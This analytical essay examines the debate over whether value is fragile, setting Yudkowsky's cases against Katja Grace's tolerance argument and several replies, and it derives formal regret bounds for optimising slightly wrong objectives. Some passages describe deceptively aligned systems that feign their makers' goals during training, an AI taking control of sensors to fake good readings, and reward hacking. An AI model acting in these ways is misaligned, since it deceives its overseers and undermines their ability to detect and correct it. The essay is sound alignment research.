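# Tolerance arguments against the fragility of value and the separability they assume

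## What does it mean to say that value is fragile?

The fragility of value is the claim that strong optimisation for values close to ours, but not the same, produces an outcome that has little value by our standards. It comes from the debate about what would happen to the long-run future if a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) agent took control of it and arranged it to suit its own goals. If the claim is true, the people who build such an agent have to get its goals almost exactly right. If it is false, an agent with roughly human goals might well bring about a roughly good future.

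The name "fragility of value" goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.) He would still be content with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things he cannot empathise with. But he thinks valuable things exist only because some agent wants them and acts to produce them. An agent that wants only paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, will make paperclips and will not create a fascinating alien culture by accident.

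### Yudkowsky's cases

A paperclip maximiser shares none of our values, so we can learn little from its failure about minds that share almost all of them. Yudkowsky imagined such minds to address that case.

One of the agents Yudkowsky imagines has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into space as it can reach. Another knows which feelings people most enjoy, but has no notion that those feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, an agent that makes genuine discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He says he doesn't quite know whether this last case is possible.

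He also says explicitly that, although some single losses would each destroy all value, not every single loss would. It is consistent with the essay that a future without humour, for example, would be somewhat poorer but still very good.

Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligent mind, if it had no desire for novelty, could fill the universe with one repeated experience without wasting anything by its own standards. He regards human boredom as one particular algorithm that evolution produced. Most agents that maximise something would explore only as long as exploring is worthwhile, then keep using the best option they had found. A mind that had lost the desire for novelty would have no motive to restore it.

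Yudkowsky's examples rely on the reader picturing each future and finding it empty. He says that the full defence draws on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and he doesn't attempt it in the essay. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is no fan of experience machines (devices that feed people pleasant illusions) but would still give up a lot to get a universe full of them rather than a universe of paperclips. So "almost nothing of worth" may be too strong even for the examples Yudkowsky chose.

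A few years later Yudkowsky added a comparison that people still repeat. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary of the institute's basic views, he says that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number would not reach somebody 90% similar to him. On this view, building a safe AI requires clearing a threshold, so aiming for improvements of ten per cent at a time is the wrong approach.

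### What an optimiser does with the wrong objective

All of this assumes that agents optimise a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent optimises by searching for the available action that leads to the highest number or, when results are uncertain, the highest average weighted by probability. How good an outcome is usually depends on several things, such as happiness, novelty or contact with reality, and each of these is called a dimension of value.

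Matter, energy, time and computing power are limited, so whatever goes to one use is unavailable for another, and an optimiser puts them wherever they increase its utility most. An agent whose utility function gives no weight to novelty is indifferent to it rather than hostile. It devotes resources to novelty only where novelty serves something else it wants, and otherwise uses them elsewhere.

That exception offers only limited comfort. The online article *complexity of value* takes the example of an agent that cares about happiness but not about freedom. Since freedom often makes people happier, the agent might protect it as a means to happiness, but only until it found a better one. The outcome that suits it best is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. An agent may also damage what it ignores. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Carlsmith quotes, observed that a system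 whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Carlsmith thinks this falls well short of a general argument for fragility. It covers only things that the objective ignores completely, and an objective can be wrong without ignoring anything.

The proxy objective is the objective an agent actually optimises, as distinct from true value. Regret measures how bad a result is by subtracting the true value of the chosen outcome from the true value of the best available one. If the best available future would be worth 100 and the agent brings about one worth 70, the regret is 30. Someone who thinks value is fragile expects a regret close to 100 from a proxy that looked very much like true value, while an opponent expects perhaps 2 or 3 from the same proxy.

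A proxy that looks very close to value can still do badly when it is optimised. The usual explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks value over ordinary outcomes stops tracking it at the extreme outcomes that optimisation selects. The term comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which sorts failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds. Goodhart's law is the rule that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for skill at basketball. The two go together among ordinary people, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs. A coach who selected for height alone from everyone in recorded history would therefore choose someone who could hardly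 play.

Garrabrant also gives a small mathematical version. Each point has a proxy score and a true score, drawn at random from a correlated bell-shaped distribution, but only points inside a large circle around the centre are allowed. A search draws some of these points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At first, drawing more points finds ones that are better on both scores. With enough draws, the search reaches the edge of the circle in the direction of the proxy, where the true score is back to its average. Without the circle, the correlation holds however far out the search goes. The damage in this model therefore comes from a limit on what is possible, combined with a search thorough enough to reach that limit.

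Carlsmith applies this idea to whole futures. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over a narrow range of options, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range. If the two functions stop agreeing there, the outcome it picks will on average have only the true value of one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as airtight, and says that much more is needed about when and why the correlation breaks. That seems right, because Garrabrant's circle proves that a correlation can fail at the extremes, but people disagree about whether it fails between two sets of values that differ only a little.

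### Adding up and depending on each other

How far an error in one dimension spreads also depends on how the dimensions combine. If a phone book lists ten friends and one entry is torn out, the other nine entries are as useful as before. The book's value is additive, meaning that it is the sum of separate contributions from each entry. The ten digits of a single phone number are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the others. A correct seventh digit is worth a great deal if the other nine are right, but nothing if one of them is wrong.

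Complements need not be as strict as digits. A mobile phone's battery and signal are also complements, because an hour of charge is worth more where reception is good, but a slightly weak signal makes a call slightly crackly without cutting it off. With substitutes, more of one thing can make up for less of another, as text messages can to some extent make up for calls.

Yudkowsky compares human value to a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong, and his cases require value to have something like that structure. If value were additive, a mind without boredom would lose whatever novelty contributes and keep everything else, including an astronomical quantity of bliss. Anyone who calls that future worthless must think either that bliss counts for little without novelty or that novelty made up nearly all of the total. The second can't be true of both novelty and consciousness, since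 two separate contributions can't each be nearly all of the same total (as long as no contribution is negative). But Yudkowsky says that more than one loss would be fatal, so he is committed to the view that some dimensions of value depend heavily on others. His cases make that fairly plausible, since a discovery that nobody is there to enjoy does seem to have lost most of its value.

### Three ways of being slightly wrong

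"Slightly wrong values" can refer to different kinds of error. An omission leaves a dimension of value out of the objective. A misweighting includes every dimension but gives some too much or too little weight. In a shortfall, the agent pursues a dimension under a slightly wrong concept, and so achieves it slightly less than fully.

Suppose an agent chooses all the music a civilisation will ever hear. If its values leave out novelty, it finds the best piece and plays it forever. If it gives novelty nine tenths of the weight it deserves, new pieces come along a little less often than they should. If it gives novelty full weight but has a slightly crude idea of what counts as new, it will occasionally treat a piece as new that listeners feel they already know. People could reasonably say that each of these agents has almost the right values, but only the first leaves its listeners with a single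 piece.

Yudkowsky's three cases from 2009 are all omissions. They leave out boredom, contact with reality, and the valuing of conscious experience, respectively. Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Katja Grace, remarks that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. The border between omissions and shortfalls is not perfectly sharp. One could say that the mind content with false experiences has a wrong concept of discovery and love, rather than no concern for reality. But its concept would be very wrong, since it achieves no discovery or love at all, whereas a mind with a shortfall, in the sense used here, still gets most of what it aims at.

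Yudkowsky means the point to cover more than omissions. In the phone number analogy, a digit is wrong rather than missing. Beside the phone number, MIRI describes an alien species whose boredom is set "much lower" than ours, and which might devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. That is closer to a misweighting, though a severe one. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky supposes that somebody has an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it. He says that the value of what an AI would create from it falls off rapidly. Here the error is in the concept itself and could be small. The three cases lend this wider claim little support, because a reader can agree that a future entirely without novelty is worthless and still have no idea what a future with 95% of the right amount would be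 worth.

Grace and others reply with a tolerance argument. They say that values a machine learns from data would probably be slightly wrong throughout, as AI-generated faces are, rather than missing a whole dimension, as a face might be missing a nose. They add that slightly wrong values lead to only slightly worse outcomes. It is unclear whether that last step assumes that value is additive, with each dimension contributing independently, or also holds if the dimensions are complements, so that the contribution of each depends on the others.

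## What does the tolerance argument claim, and on what premises?

Katja Grace first made the argument in 2019, in a short blog post about her own confusions. She noted that people usually illustrate fragility with somebody who tries to write down what makes a future good and forgets something, such as boredom or consciousness. She doubted that anyone would end up that far off. A machine learning program, which picks up patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, could learn what human flourishing looks like in many scenarios, and she expected the result to be much closer than a definition written by hand. She also wasn't sure that writing it by hand was hopeless, because the stories of failure come from a writer who spends an hour imagining somebody careless, and a hundred people working for a hundred years might get pretty close.

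Grace accepted that neither method would recover human values exactly, but she doubted that a small error would destroy all value. She thought the case for catastrophe rested on a few examples in which the written values leave something out entirely, and on the assumption that the AI takes over too suddenly for anyone to correct it afterwards. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem in a sudden takeover, though perhaps not one that destroys all value. If power passed to AI more slowly, she thought people might still recognise the result as a wonderful future, though not the best one they could have designed.

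Three years later Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed the gaps she saw in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning human extinction or something about as bad. One premise of that argument is that value is fragile. Grace thinks "fragile" is an odd word for what Yudkowsky's examples show, which is that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero". In her view this implies little about smaller perturbations. She expects smaller perturbations from a system trained on a lot of data to mimic something, whether faces or values. She suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the real plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after the plan had changed.

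She is right about the logic, even if the dimensions of value are complements. Suppose a future's worth is its happiness multiplied by its novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A future with perfect happiness and no novelty is worth 0, which is Yudkowsky's verdict on the mind without boredom. A future with perfect happiness and 95% of the right amount of novelty is worth 0.95. So someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about omissions and still think that small errors do little damage. But the omissions are also consistent with a formula on which any future with less than 99% of the right amount of novelty is worthless.

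### How far off would learned values be?

Grace writes d for the distance between our values and the values a system acquires in a particular training run. She knows of two things that increase d. The first is that training uses a finite number of examples, so the function the system learns will not exactly match the true one, though this error shrinks with more data. The second is that training might accidentally produce a deceptively aligned mesa-optimiser, which is a system that has a goal of its own, understands its situation, and pretends to have the goal its makers want so that they will release it. Its goal could be almost anything, so Grace concedes that d would probably be unacceptably large in that case.

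One commenter on the 2019 post had already explained why a deceptive system's values need not be close to ours. Training keeps a system's goals near the intended ones by correcting them when they lead to bad behaviour. If a system behaves well only to get through training, its trainers see nothing to correct, so its real goals can be any distance from the intended ones. The commenter also warned that a system could come out of training honest and become deceptive later, once people were using it, and thought that Grace's argument mostly holds for systems whose goals are slightly off but fails for deceptive ones.

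This is a serious limit on the tolerance argument, but it does not depend on how the dimensions of value combine. If deception is likely, learned values won't be only slightly wrong, so it hardly matters what slightly wrong values would do. The argument therefore has to be conditional, and Grace treats it that way, saying that d is plausibly very small if the people doing the training avoid creating such systems.

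Grace says that nobody knows how small d has to be. She thinks that some distance must be tolerable, because human beings probably differ in their values even after long reflection. To conclude that we are doomed, it is then not enough to argue that we can't align AI perfectly. We would have to argue that we can't get close enough. Since the threshold is unknown, training might still fail to meet it, and Grace doesn't claim that it will succeed. She presents the whole essay as a list of gaps, some of which other people may be able to fill.

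As further evidence, which she calls minor, she says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether the AI would have a slightly different concept of justice. She also asks whether it would value satisfaction "a smidgen more relative to joy than it should", and whether that would be a moral disaster because it happened across the whole cosmos. The first example would be a shortfall and the second a misweighting, and neither sounds like it would destroy everything worth having.

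"Minor" seems about right. People who worry about extremal Goodhart expect trouble from outcomes far outside ordinary experience, which are the hardest to think of as examples. Grace also suggests a third, worse possibility. The AI might see how much people leave undone, conclude that they want things to stay much as they are, and crush every attempt at improvement. That future would be bleak for anyone who hoped for much more than the present. Yet the AI's mistake might be hard to detect from the data, because people who don't try to change the world may be content with it or may just be tired. It isn't obvious whether this is a slight difference in values or an enormous one.

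### The argument in three steps

Grace doesn't set her reasoning out as a formal argument, but it can be rebuilt as one.

1. The learning premise: values that a machine learns from data about us will differ only slightly from ours.
2. The selection premise: an agent that optimises for slightly different values will choose an outcome only slightly different from the one that our values would choose, or at least an outcome of similar worth.
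3. The worth premise: an outcome only slightly different from the best one is only slightly worse.

It follows that an agent with learned values would bring about a future only slightly worse than the best one available. Grace grants here that the agent is a powerful optimiser with control over the future. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace argues that AI systems may not be optimisers of this kind, which is a separate reason for hope.

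The selection premise needs its second half ("or at least an outcome of similar worth") because tiny differences in values can lead to completely different choices. Suppose the AI that slightly overrates satisfaction has 100 units of resources, and each unit adds 1 to the true value of the future if spent on joy and 0.98 if spent on satisfaction. The best plan is to spend everything on joy, for a total of 100. If the AI overrates satisfaction by 3%, it will value each unit spent on satisfaction at about 1.01 and spend everything on that instead. The resulting future contains none of the joy that makes up the best one, but its true value is 98, so the regret is 2.

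Value in this example is additive, and we are protected because the AI was nearly right about what each outcome was worth. This form of the argument doesn't need the worth premise, because the selection premise already gives an outcome of similar worth. But it does require showing that the AI's values are nearly right about every outcome it might choose, which is a stronger claim than it may sound.

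The other version of the argument relies on the two outcomes having similar contents, and here additivity could help. Suppose there are ten dimensions of value, each contributing up to 10 points in proportion to how fully the agent achieves it, and the agent achieves each of them 97% of the way. If value is additive, the agent loses 0.3 points in each dimension, or 3 points out of 100. If the dimensions depend on each other, we also have to consider how, for example, a little less novelty affects the value of happiness, and the total loss might be more than 3 points.

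However, additivity does not guarantee a small loss. Suppose the ten contributions still add up, but each one vanishes if the agent achieves less than 99% of it. An agent that achieves 97% of everything would then produce a future worth nothing, even though value is still additive. Some goods may be like this, as a secret is no longer a secret once a single outsider has heard it. Additivity is also not necessary for a small loss, since happiness multiplied by novelty loses only 5% when novelty falls by 5%. The worth premise requires that value not drop steeply near the best outcome, and both sums and products can meet or fail that requirement.

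Grace says there may be a large region around her own values that is also pretty good by her lights, without many terrible value systems next to it. This is a claim about steepness. She does not say in either text how the dimensions of value combine. Weighing satisfaction "relative to" joy does not imply that value is additive, because the factors of a product can have weights too (joy might be raised to a higher power than satisfaction).

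If value changes smoothly, then some error is small enough to be harmless, but Grace still has to give a reason to believe that the error in a real training run is that small. Someone who assumes that value is a sum of contributions from separate dimensions, each changing gradually, could estimate the loss one dimension at a time. Without that assumption, Grace needs another basis for the estimate, and the only one she offers is that she can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic.

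### Slightly different by what measure?

In a comment on the 2019 post, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend), objected to the word "slightly". He said that nobody has defined a distance between sets of values, and that whether value is fragile depends on which distance one picks. Two sets of values that look similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and two that look different may be close together. He allowed that value may not be very fragile by human standards of similarity. But he thought that it definitely is fragile by many mathematically simple standards, and that we don't know how to write the human standard down.

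Written sentences have the same problem. "The water is now safe to drink" and "The water is not safe to drink" differ by only one letter out of more than twenty, but they have opposite meanings, which matters to somebody who is thirsty.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that machine learning is good at learning measures of distance. He pointed out that simple hand-written rules for recognising pictures or speech would be very fragile too, but machine learning copes with both tasks. He raised the counterexample that small changes to a picture can make an image classifier badly wrong. He thought those classifiers had learned from data that was too poor, and that a system that could also touch things, hear them and see the results of its actions would come to understand the world much as we do. He did not say that the same data would teach it what we value, and admitted that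 he didn't know what data would.

Wentworth still disagreed, arguing that a system can become excellent at predicting the missing part of a picture without judging similarity as people do, and that only the second ability helps with values. More data might produce both abilities, but he asked how anyone could tell. Shah answered that he was making a prediction, not a guarantee. He expected vision systems with rich enough data to learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the same for values, and he thought a prediction nobody could verify was useless for safety. He gave the example of an engineer responsible for the world's largest bridge, whose assistant reports that a scaled-up standard design would probably stand, judging by millions of earlier bridges. The engineer would still refuse to build it until somebody had run simulations.

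By then Shah and Wentworth were answering different questions, as Shah remarked with some frustration. The 2019 post was about what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could rely on. One can consistently think that learned values would probably be close enough and that it would be reckless to bet the future on it. Shah wanted to build a system that tries to be helpful, as a personal assistant does without fully knowing the employer's values, not one that guesses human values and then optimises for them. He also conceded that freezing what a system had learned about human values and then greatly increasing its capabilities would be reasonably likely to go badly.

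Wentworth's original point still holds after the exchange, and it applies to all three steps. "Slightly" has to mean the same thing in the learning premise and the selection premise. When engineers say a trained system has a small error, they usually mean a small average error on examples like those it trained on. An agent that optimises for what it has learned may choose an outcome quite unlike any of those examples. If the learning premise is about the average and the selection premise is about the outcome the agent picks, both could be true and the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

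### Which error, and which optimiser?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and its comments about a year later and thought the whole debate had overlooked that fragility is a sensitivity, a measure of how much the goodness of the final outcome changes when we disturb the motives of whoever is shaping the future. On his account, fragility therefore depends on the disturbance and on what happens afterwards. An error in training a system, for example, is a different kind of disturbance from an error written directly into a maximiser's utility function. The same flawed objective may also be ruinous if a maximiser pursues it but tolerable if the system is a quantiliser, a milder optimiser that picks at random among its better-scoring options instead of taking the best one.

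Turner thought that this explained why people talked past each other. Someone who imagines a maximiser that takes over quickly says that value is fragile, while someone who imagines many systems arriving gradually, under incentives that keep them roughly in line, says that it isn't. The two might agree completely about what is valuable and even about how wrong the AI's values would be. Turner also noticed that Grace's summary of the traditional argument goes straight from a slightly wrong description of value to a worthless future. Somebody has to give that description to a powerful optimiser and run it, and the argument should state that step explicitly.

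Wentworth replied that leaving the optimiser out was useful. If people can work out under which measures of distance human values are fragile, he argued, they can apply the answer to a sudden takeover, a gradual one or any other scenario by asking which measure is relevant there. He and Turner eventually more or less agreed on how to put the question. They would take the world that scores highest on a slightly altered version of the true utility function and ask how it scores on the true one.

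He added a small model of what an answer might look like. Close to the best possible world, the loss of value is roughly a constant times the square of the distance moved away from it, and the constant depends on the direction. (The constants come from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the utility function.) Suppose the best world is worth 100, and the constant is 1 in a direction we hardly care about and 1,000 in a direction we care about a great deal. A move of 0.1 then loses 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Halving the move to 0.05 reduces the larger loss to 2.5. If the agent's circumstances only let it move in directions we hardly care about, its mistakes do little harm.

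Wentworth said that the model has a very long list of problems. An important one here is that it only describes worlds close to the best one, while the AI that overrated satisfaction jumped straight from all joy to none. Still, the model is the closest the exchange comes to a mathematical version of the worth premise, and it works for any smooth utility function, whether or not that function is a sum across dimensions.

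### Errors that are small almost everywhere

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) grant that some small differences between an AI's utility function and the true one are fine. If the two differ by at most a small amount in every possible state of the world, then optimising for the AI's function gives nearly the best result, with a regret at most proportional to that amount. Their premise is that the uniform error is small, meaning the largest gap between proxy and true value over all the outcomes the agent could bring about. They place no condition on how the dimensions of value combine.

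They worry about an objective that is almost perfect in simple situations, which people can easily judge, and completely wrong in some others. Their main example comes from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell us what it knows. In the example, an AI takes control of all the sensors that people use to check on the world and makes them show that everything is fine when it isn't. Suppose people had trained the AI by rewarding the outcomes they rated highly. In nearly all normal situations the sensors work, so an outcome that looks good is good, and the reward is basically correct. But the reward is also high when the AI has faked the readings.

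More data of the same kind would not remove this error, because the people who supply the ratings are looking at the same sensors. Jenner and Treutlein therefore don't think the core problem is the limited number of examples, which is one of the two things that increase Grace's d. In their view, even a system that had learned exactly what people would say about any pair of outcomes would not be safe to optimise for. It would select futures that look good to people, which may not be the ones people would choose if they knew more and had longer to think. Jenner and Treutlein also point out that the AI might know that this isn't what people want. That knowledge would help only if its makers had found a way to direct the AI towards its best understanding of what people want.

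They don't think Grace's slightly different concept of justice is a central example of what could go wrong. Their reply to her challenge is, in effect, that the difference between "things are good" and "things look good to us" is almost always slight in ordinary life but catastrophic when a powerful agent optimises for the wrong one.

This reply seems the most damaging because it challenges the tolerance argument without relying on deception or disputing that small uniform errors are harmless. As a thought experiment, it can show that an objective might fit nearly all the data and still be disastrous, but not how often training would produce such an objective. Jenner and Treutlein present the faked sensors as only one example of what could go wrong, and they mention that a trained agent might not end up optimising for the reward signal at all, in which case a flaw in the reward might matter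 less. Their objection holds whether or not value is additive. If every sensor reports happiness, novelty and discovery, but none of these exists, their contributions come to nothing whether they are added or multiplied.

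## When does a slightly wrong objective do little harm whatever form value takes?

Jenner and Treutlein conceded that an objective with only a small error in every possible state does little harm. To prove this, let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x and P(x) its score under the proxy. Suppose U and P differ by at most ε, a small positive number, on every outcome the agent could bring about. Let a be the available outcome with the highest true value, and b the one with the highest proxy score, which a perfect optimiser of the proxy chooses.

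1. U(b) ≥ P(b) − ε, because the proxy overrates b by at most ε.
2. P(b) ≥ P(a), because no available outcome has a higher proxy score than b.
3. P(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the proxy underrates a by at most ε.

Together these give U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. The proof compares only total values, so it holds whether U adds its dimensions, multiplies them or combines them in a way nobody could write down.

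Suppose an agent can bring about one of three futures, with true values of 100, 97 and 60, and its proxy scores them at 98, 99 and 62, an error of 2 each time. The agent chooses the second future and loses 3, which is within the 4 that the bound allows. It would choose the third only if the proxy overrated that future by more than 39. The bound also implies that an agent that loses 90 points out of 100 must have an objective that is wrong by at least 45 about some future within its reach.

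An agent can have a large regret without making things worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that regret, the distance from the best outcome, can't distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophic one. They compare the result with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. A future worth 70, with a regret of 30, is a great improvement if the world without the agent would be worth 40, but a serious setback if that world would be worth 95.

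### Overrating is worse than underrating

The 2ε bound treats overrating and underrating alike, which makes it stricter than it needs to be. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound for any objective and any proxy. For each available outcome, they add the amount by which it falls short of the best to the amount by which the proxy underrates it. The regret is at most the smallest of these sums plus the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any outcome.

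A proxy could therefore underrate nearly every good future by 50 points and still do little harm. If the best future is worth 100, and the proxy correctly scores one future worth 98 and overrates nothing, the agent loses at most 2 points. But if the proxy scores a million futures correctly, including the best one, and gives 101 to a single worthless future, the agent will choose the worthless future and lose all 100 points.

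*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a test with errors of this concentrated kind, which starts from a correct reward function and adds a bonus to only three of the possible moves. The policies (rules for choosing actions) that scored best under three proxies made this way came at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true performance. The researchers picked the moves and the bonus to produce poor results, so the test shows that a few errors can be enough to cause poor performance, but not how often such errors arise.

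The post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* relaxes the requirement further. An error counts only in proportion to how often the AI, or the policy we compare it with, visits the states where the error occurs. We can also compare the AI with a competent human instead of the best possible policy. If the proxy doesn't much underrate what the human would do or much overrate what the AI does, an AI that optimises it will do at most slightly worse than the human. This guarantee is modest, but people know much more about the value of what they already do than about the value of the best available future.

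All these results depend on how well the agent optimises its proxy. If it gets only within η of the highest available score, the second line of the proof weakens by η and the bound becomes 2ε + η. η may be large. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how training can stall near a bad output with a middling proxy score, even though the best output scores higher. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue more generally that training can't be relied on to produce a model that satisfies its specified objective. So if the agent's objective differs from the one its designers specified, ε has to measure the error in the agent's objective.

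### Small changes near the best outcome

The 2ε bound starts from two similar objectives. The tolerance argument can also start from two similar outcomes, and that version doesn't require additivity either, at least for small enough changes.

Suppose a future's worth is its happiness multiplied by its novelty, and both fall from 1 to 0.97. The product falls to 0.9409, whereas subtracting 0.03 for each loss would give 0.94. The difference of 0.0009 comes from the interaction between happiness and novelty, and is 0.03 times 0.03. If each loss were 0.01, the separate losses would add up to 0.02 and the interaction would be only 0.0001.

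The same thing happens with any smooth function. Near a given point, the change in value is the sum of a separate term for each dimension, proportional to the change in that dimension, and a remainder made up of squares and products of the changes. Interactions between dimensions appear only in this remainder, which shrinks much faster than the changes do. So even when the dimensions are complements, we can estimate a small enough loss one dimension at a time. This doesn't work for Yudkowsky's phone number example, where value isn't smooth, and the separate losses could still add up to a lot if there are many dimensions.

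In this example the losses were proportional to the errors because happiness and novelty were both at their maximum and could only fall. Often, though, the agent could depart from the best outcome in either direction, for instance by moving resources from happiness to novelty or back. The proportional terms then cancel out, because otherwise a small move in one direction would raise value and the starting point wouldn't have been the best. Suppose happiness gets a share s of a fixed budget, novelty gets the rest, and value is 4s(1 − s). An even split is best, with a value of 1. Moving 3% of the budget from one to the other reduces value only to 0.9964.

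Wentworth's model, in which the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best world, describes this second situation. The Hessian behind his model records not only how sharply value curves as each dimension changes but also how the dimensions interact. Now that the proportional terms are gone, those interactions can't be ignored. Let p and q be the amounts by which happiness and novelty depart from their levels in the best world, and suppose that the loss is

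500(p − q)² + ½(p + q)².

If only one of the two quantities is off by 0.1, the loss is about 5. If both are too high by 0.1, the loss is only 0.02, because they are still in balance. If one is too high by 0.1 and the other too low by 0.1, the loss is 20. Adding the two separate losses would give about 10, which is wrong in both cases. But small errors still do little damage, since halving both errors reduces the loss from 20 to 5.

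The two directions in this formula, changing both goods together and trading one for the other, are the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Value curves much more sharply along the trade-off, so a move of the same size loses more value in that direction. But the agent also moves less in a sharply curved direction if its proxy has the same curvature. Suppose the true loss from moving a distance d is kd², and the proxy wrongly adds a bonus of 2 for each unit moved. The agent moves until the bonus no longer outweighs the extra loss, at a distance of 1/k. If k is 1, it moves 1 unit and loses 1, and if k is 1,000, it moves 0.001 and loses 0.001. A direction we care about a lot is therefore more dangerous when the proxy doesn't reflect how much we care.

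### A different future of nearly the same worth

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal from the group Dovetail, makes a similar point about objectives in general. If something like a convex loss function represents our values, a small change in its parameters changes the location and the value of the best outcome only a little. A convex function of two variables can look like a bowl, with the best outcome at the bottom. But a flat, tilted surface is also convex. Its lowest point is on its edge, and a small change in the tilt can move that point to the opposite edge.

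The AI that overrated satisfaction by 3% gave up joy altogether, but the future it chose was worth almost as much as the best one. Value was linear in that example, meaning that each unit of resources contributed the same amount however many the AI had already spent. To keep the chosen outcome close to the best one, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction, but the outcome's worth can stay close without any curvature. The proxy's largest error was 2.94, for the all-satisfaction future, which was worth 98 but scored 100.94. The 2ε bound therefore limited the loss to 5.88. The bound from Buckman and colleagues limited it to 2.94, because the proxy was exactly right about the all-joy future. The actual loss was 2, within both bounds.

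The claim that a slightly wrong objective changes the chosen outcome only a little is easily confused with the claim that it makes the outcome only a little worse. Showing that an AI with slightly wrong values would build an unrecognisable future refutes only the first claim. That future might still be almost as good as the best one, although people attached to particular features of the best one may find this hard to believe.

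The Dovetail proposal also gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, which is essentially a one-bit change but makes the agent seek the worst outcome it can reach. This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, because the error in the scores is large. If true values run from 0 to 100, the altered function gives the best outcome a score of −100, an error of 200.

### Rewards that accumulate over time

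Many AI systems have objectives that score each moment instead of a whole future. Turner gives the corresponding bound: if the reward function is wrong by at most ε in every state, an agent that optimises it perfectly loses at most 2ε per time step.

Designers often also make the agent discount the future, multiplying a reward by some number γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The total loss can then be as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), a bound Turner calls "horrible" in a comment on the post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*. If ε is 0.01, the loss can reach 2 when γ is 0.99 and 20 when γ is 0.999. But if rewards run from 0 to 1, the most an agent could collect also rises, from 100 to 1,000, so the loss is at most 2% of the maximum in both cases. The bound is much less reassuring when even the best policy earns very little per step. If the most it could earn were 0.02 per step, an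 error of 0.01 would allow the agent to lose all of it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment where this goes badly wrong. It has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent has to go back to waiting, usually for a long time, and then through the preparatory state again. If the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 98 steps, a full round takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy earns 0.99 per step.

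Suppose that the proxy is correct except that it gives the preparatory state a reward of 5. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 5 per step and going round earns 1.05, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. The error of 6 is about six times what the best policy can earn per step, though it is small compared with the goal's reward of 100. The 2ε bound still holds, but it allows a loss of 12 per step, and the best and worst policies are only 1.99 apart.

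Additivity gave no protection here, since the total is a sum of rewards over time. The error is also natural. Somebody who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health, and an AI watching might conclude that vegetables are good in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can make this mistake when the choices reflect what people expect to happen later.

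### The error has to be small on every outcome within reach

The 2ε bound requires the proxy to be accurate about every outcome the agent could bring about, including ones nobody has thought of. Wentworth, in another comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, sums this up by saying that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. One of his examples is a reward the British offered for dead snakes, hoping to get rid of snakes, which led people to farm them. The number of dead snakes may have been a reasonable measure while people were only catching wild ones, but it was no longer even roughly right once they could farm them.

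An agent that becomes more capable can therefore do worse with the same proxy. We can add a fourth future to the earlier three, which were worth 100, 97 and 60. In the fourth, worth 5, the agent has faked the evidence and the proxy score is 110. This future makes no difference as long as the agent can't bring it about. Once the agent can, the uniform error rises from 2 to 105 and the regret from 3 to 95.

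Buckman and colleagues give a reason to expect such overrated options when an agent learns from a fixed set of data. Most possible policies are bad, and the agent has too little data to be sure about most of them. Some bad ones will probably get scores that are much too high, and the agent looks for high scores. Their remedy is pessimism, marking down options whose value is uncertain. The agent may then miss some good options, but it is less likely to choose a terrible one.

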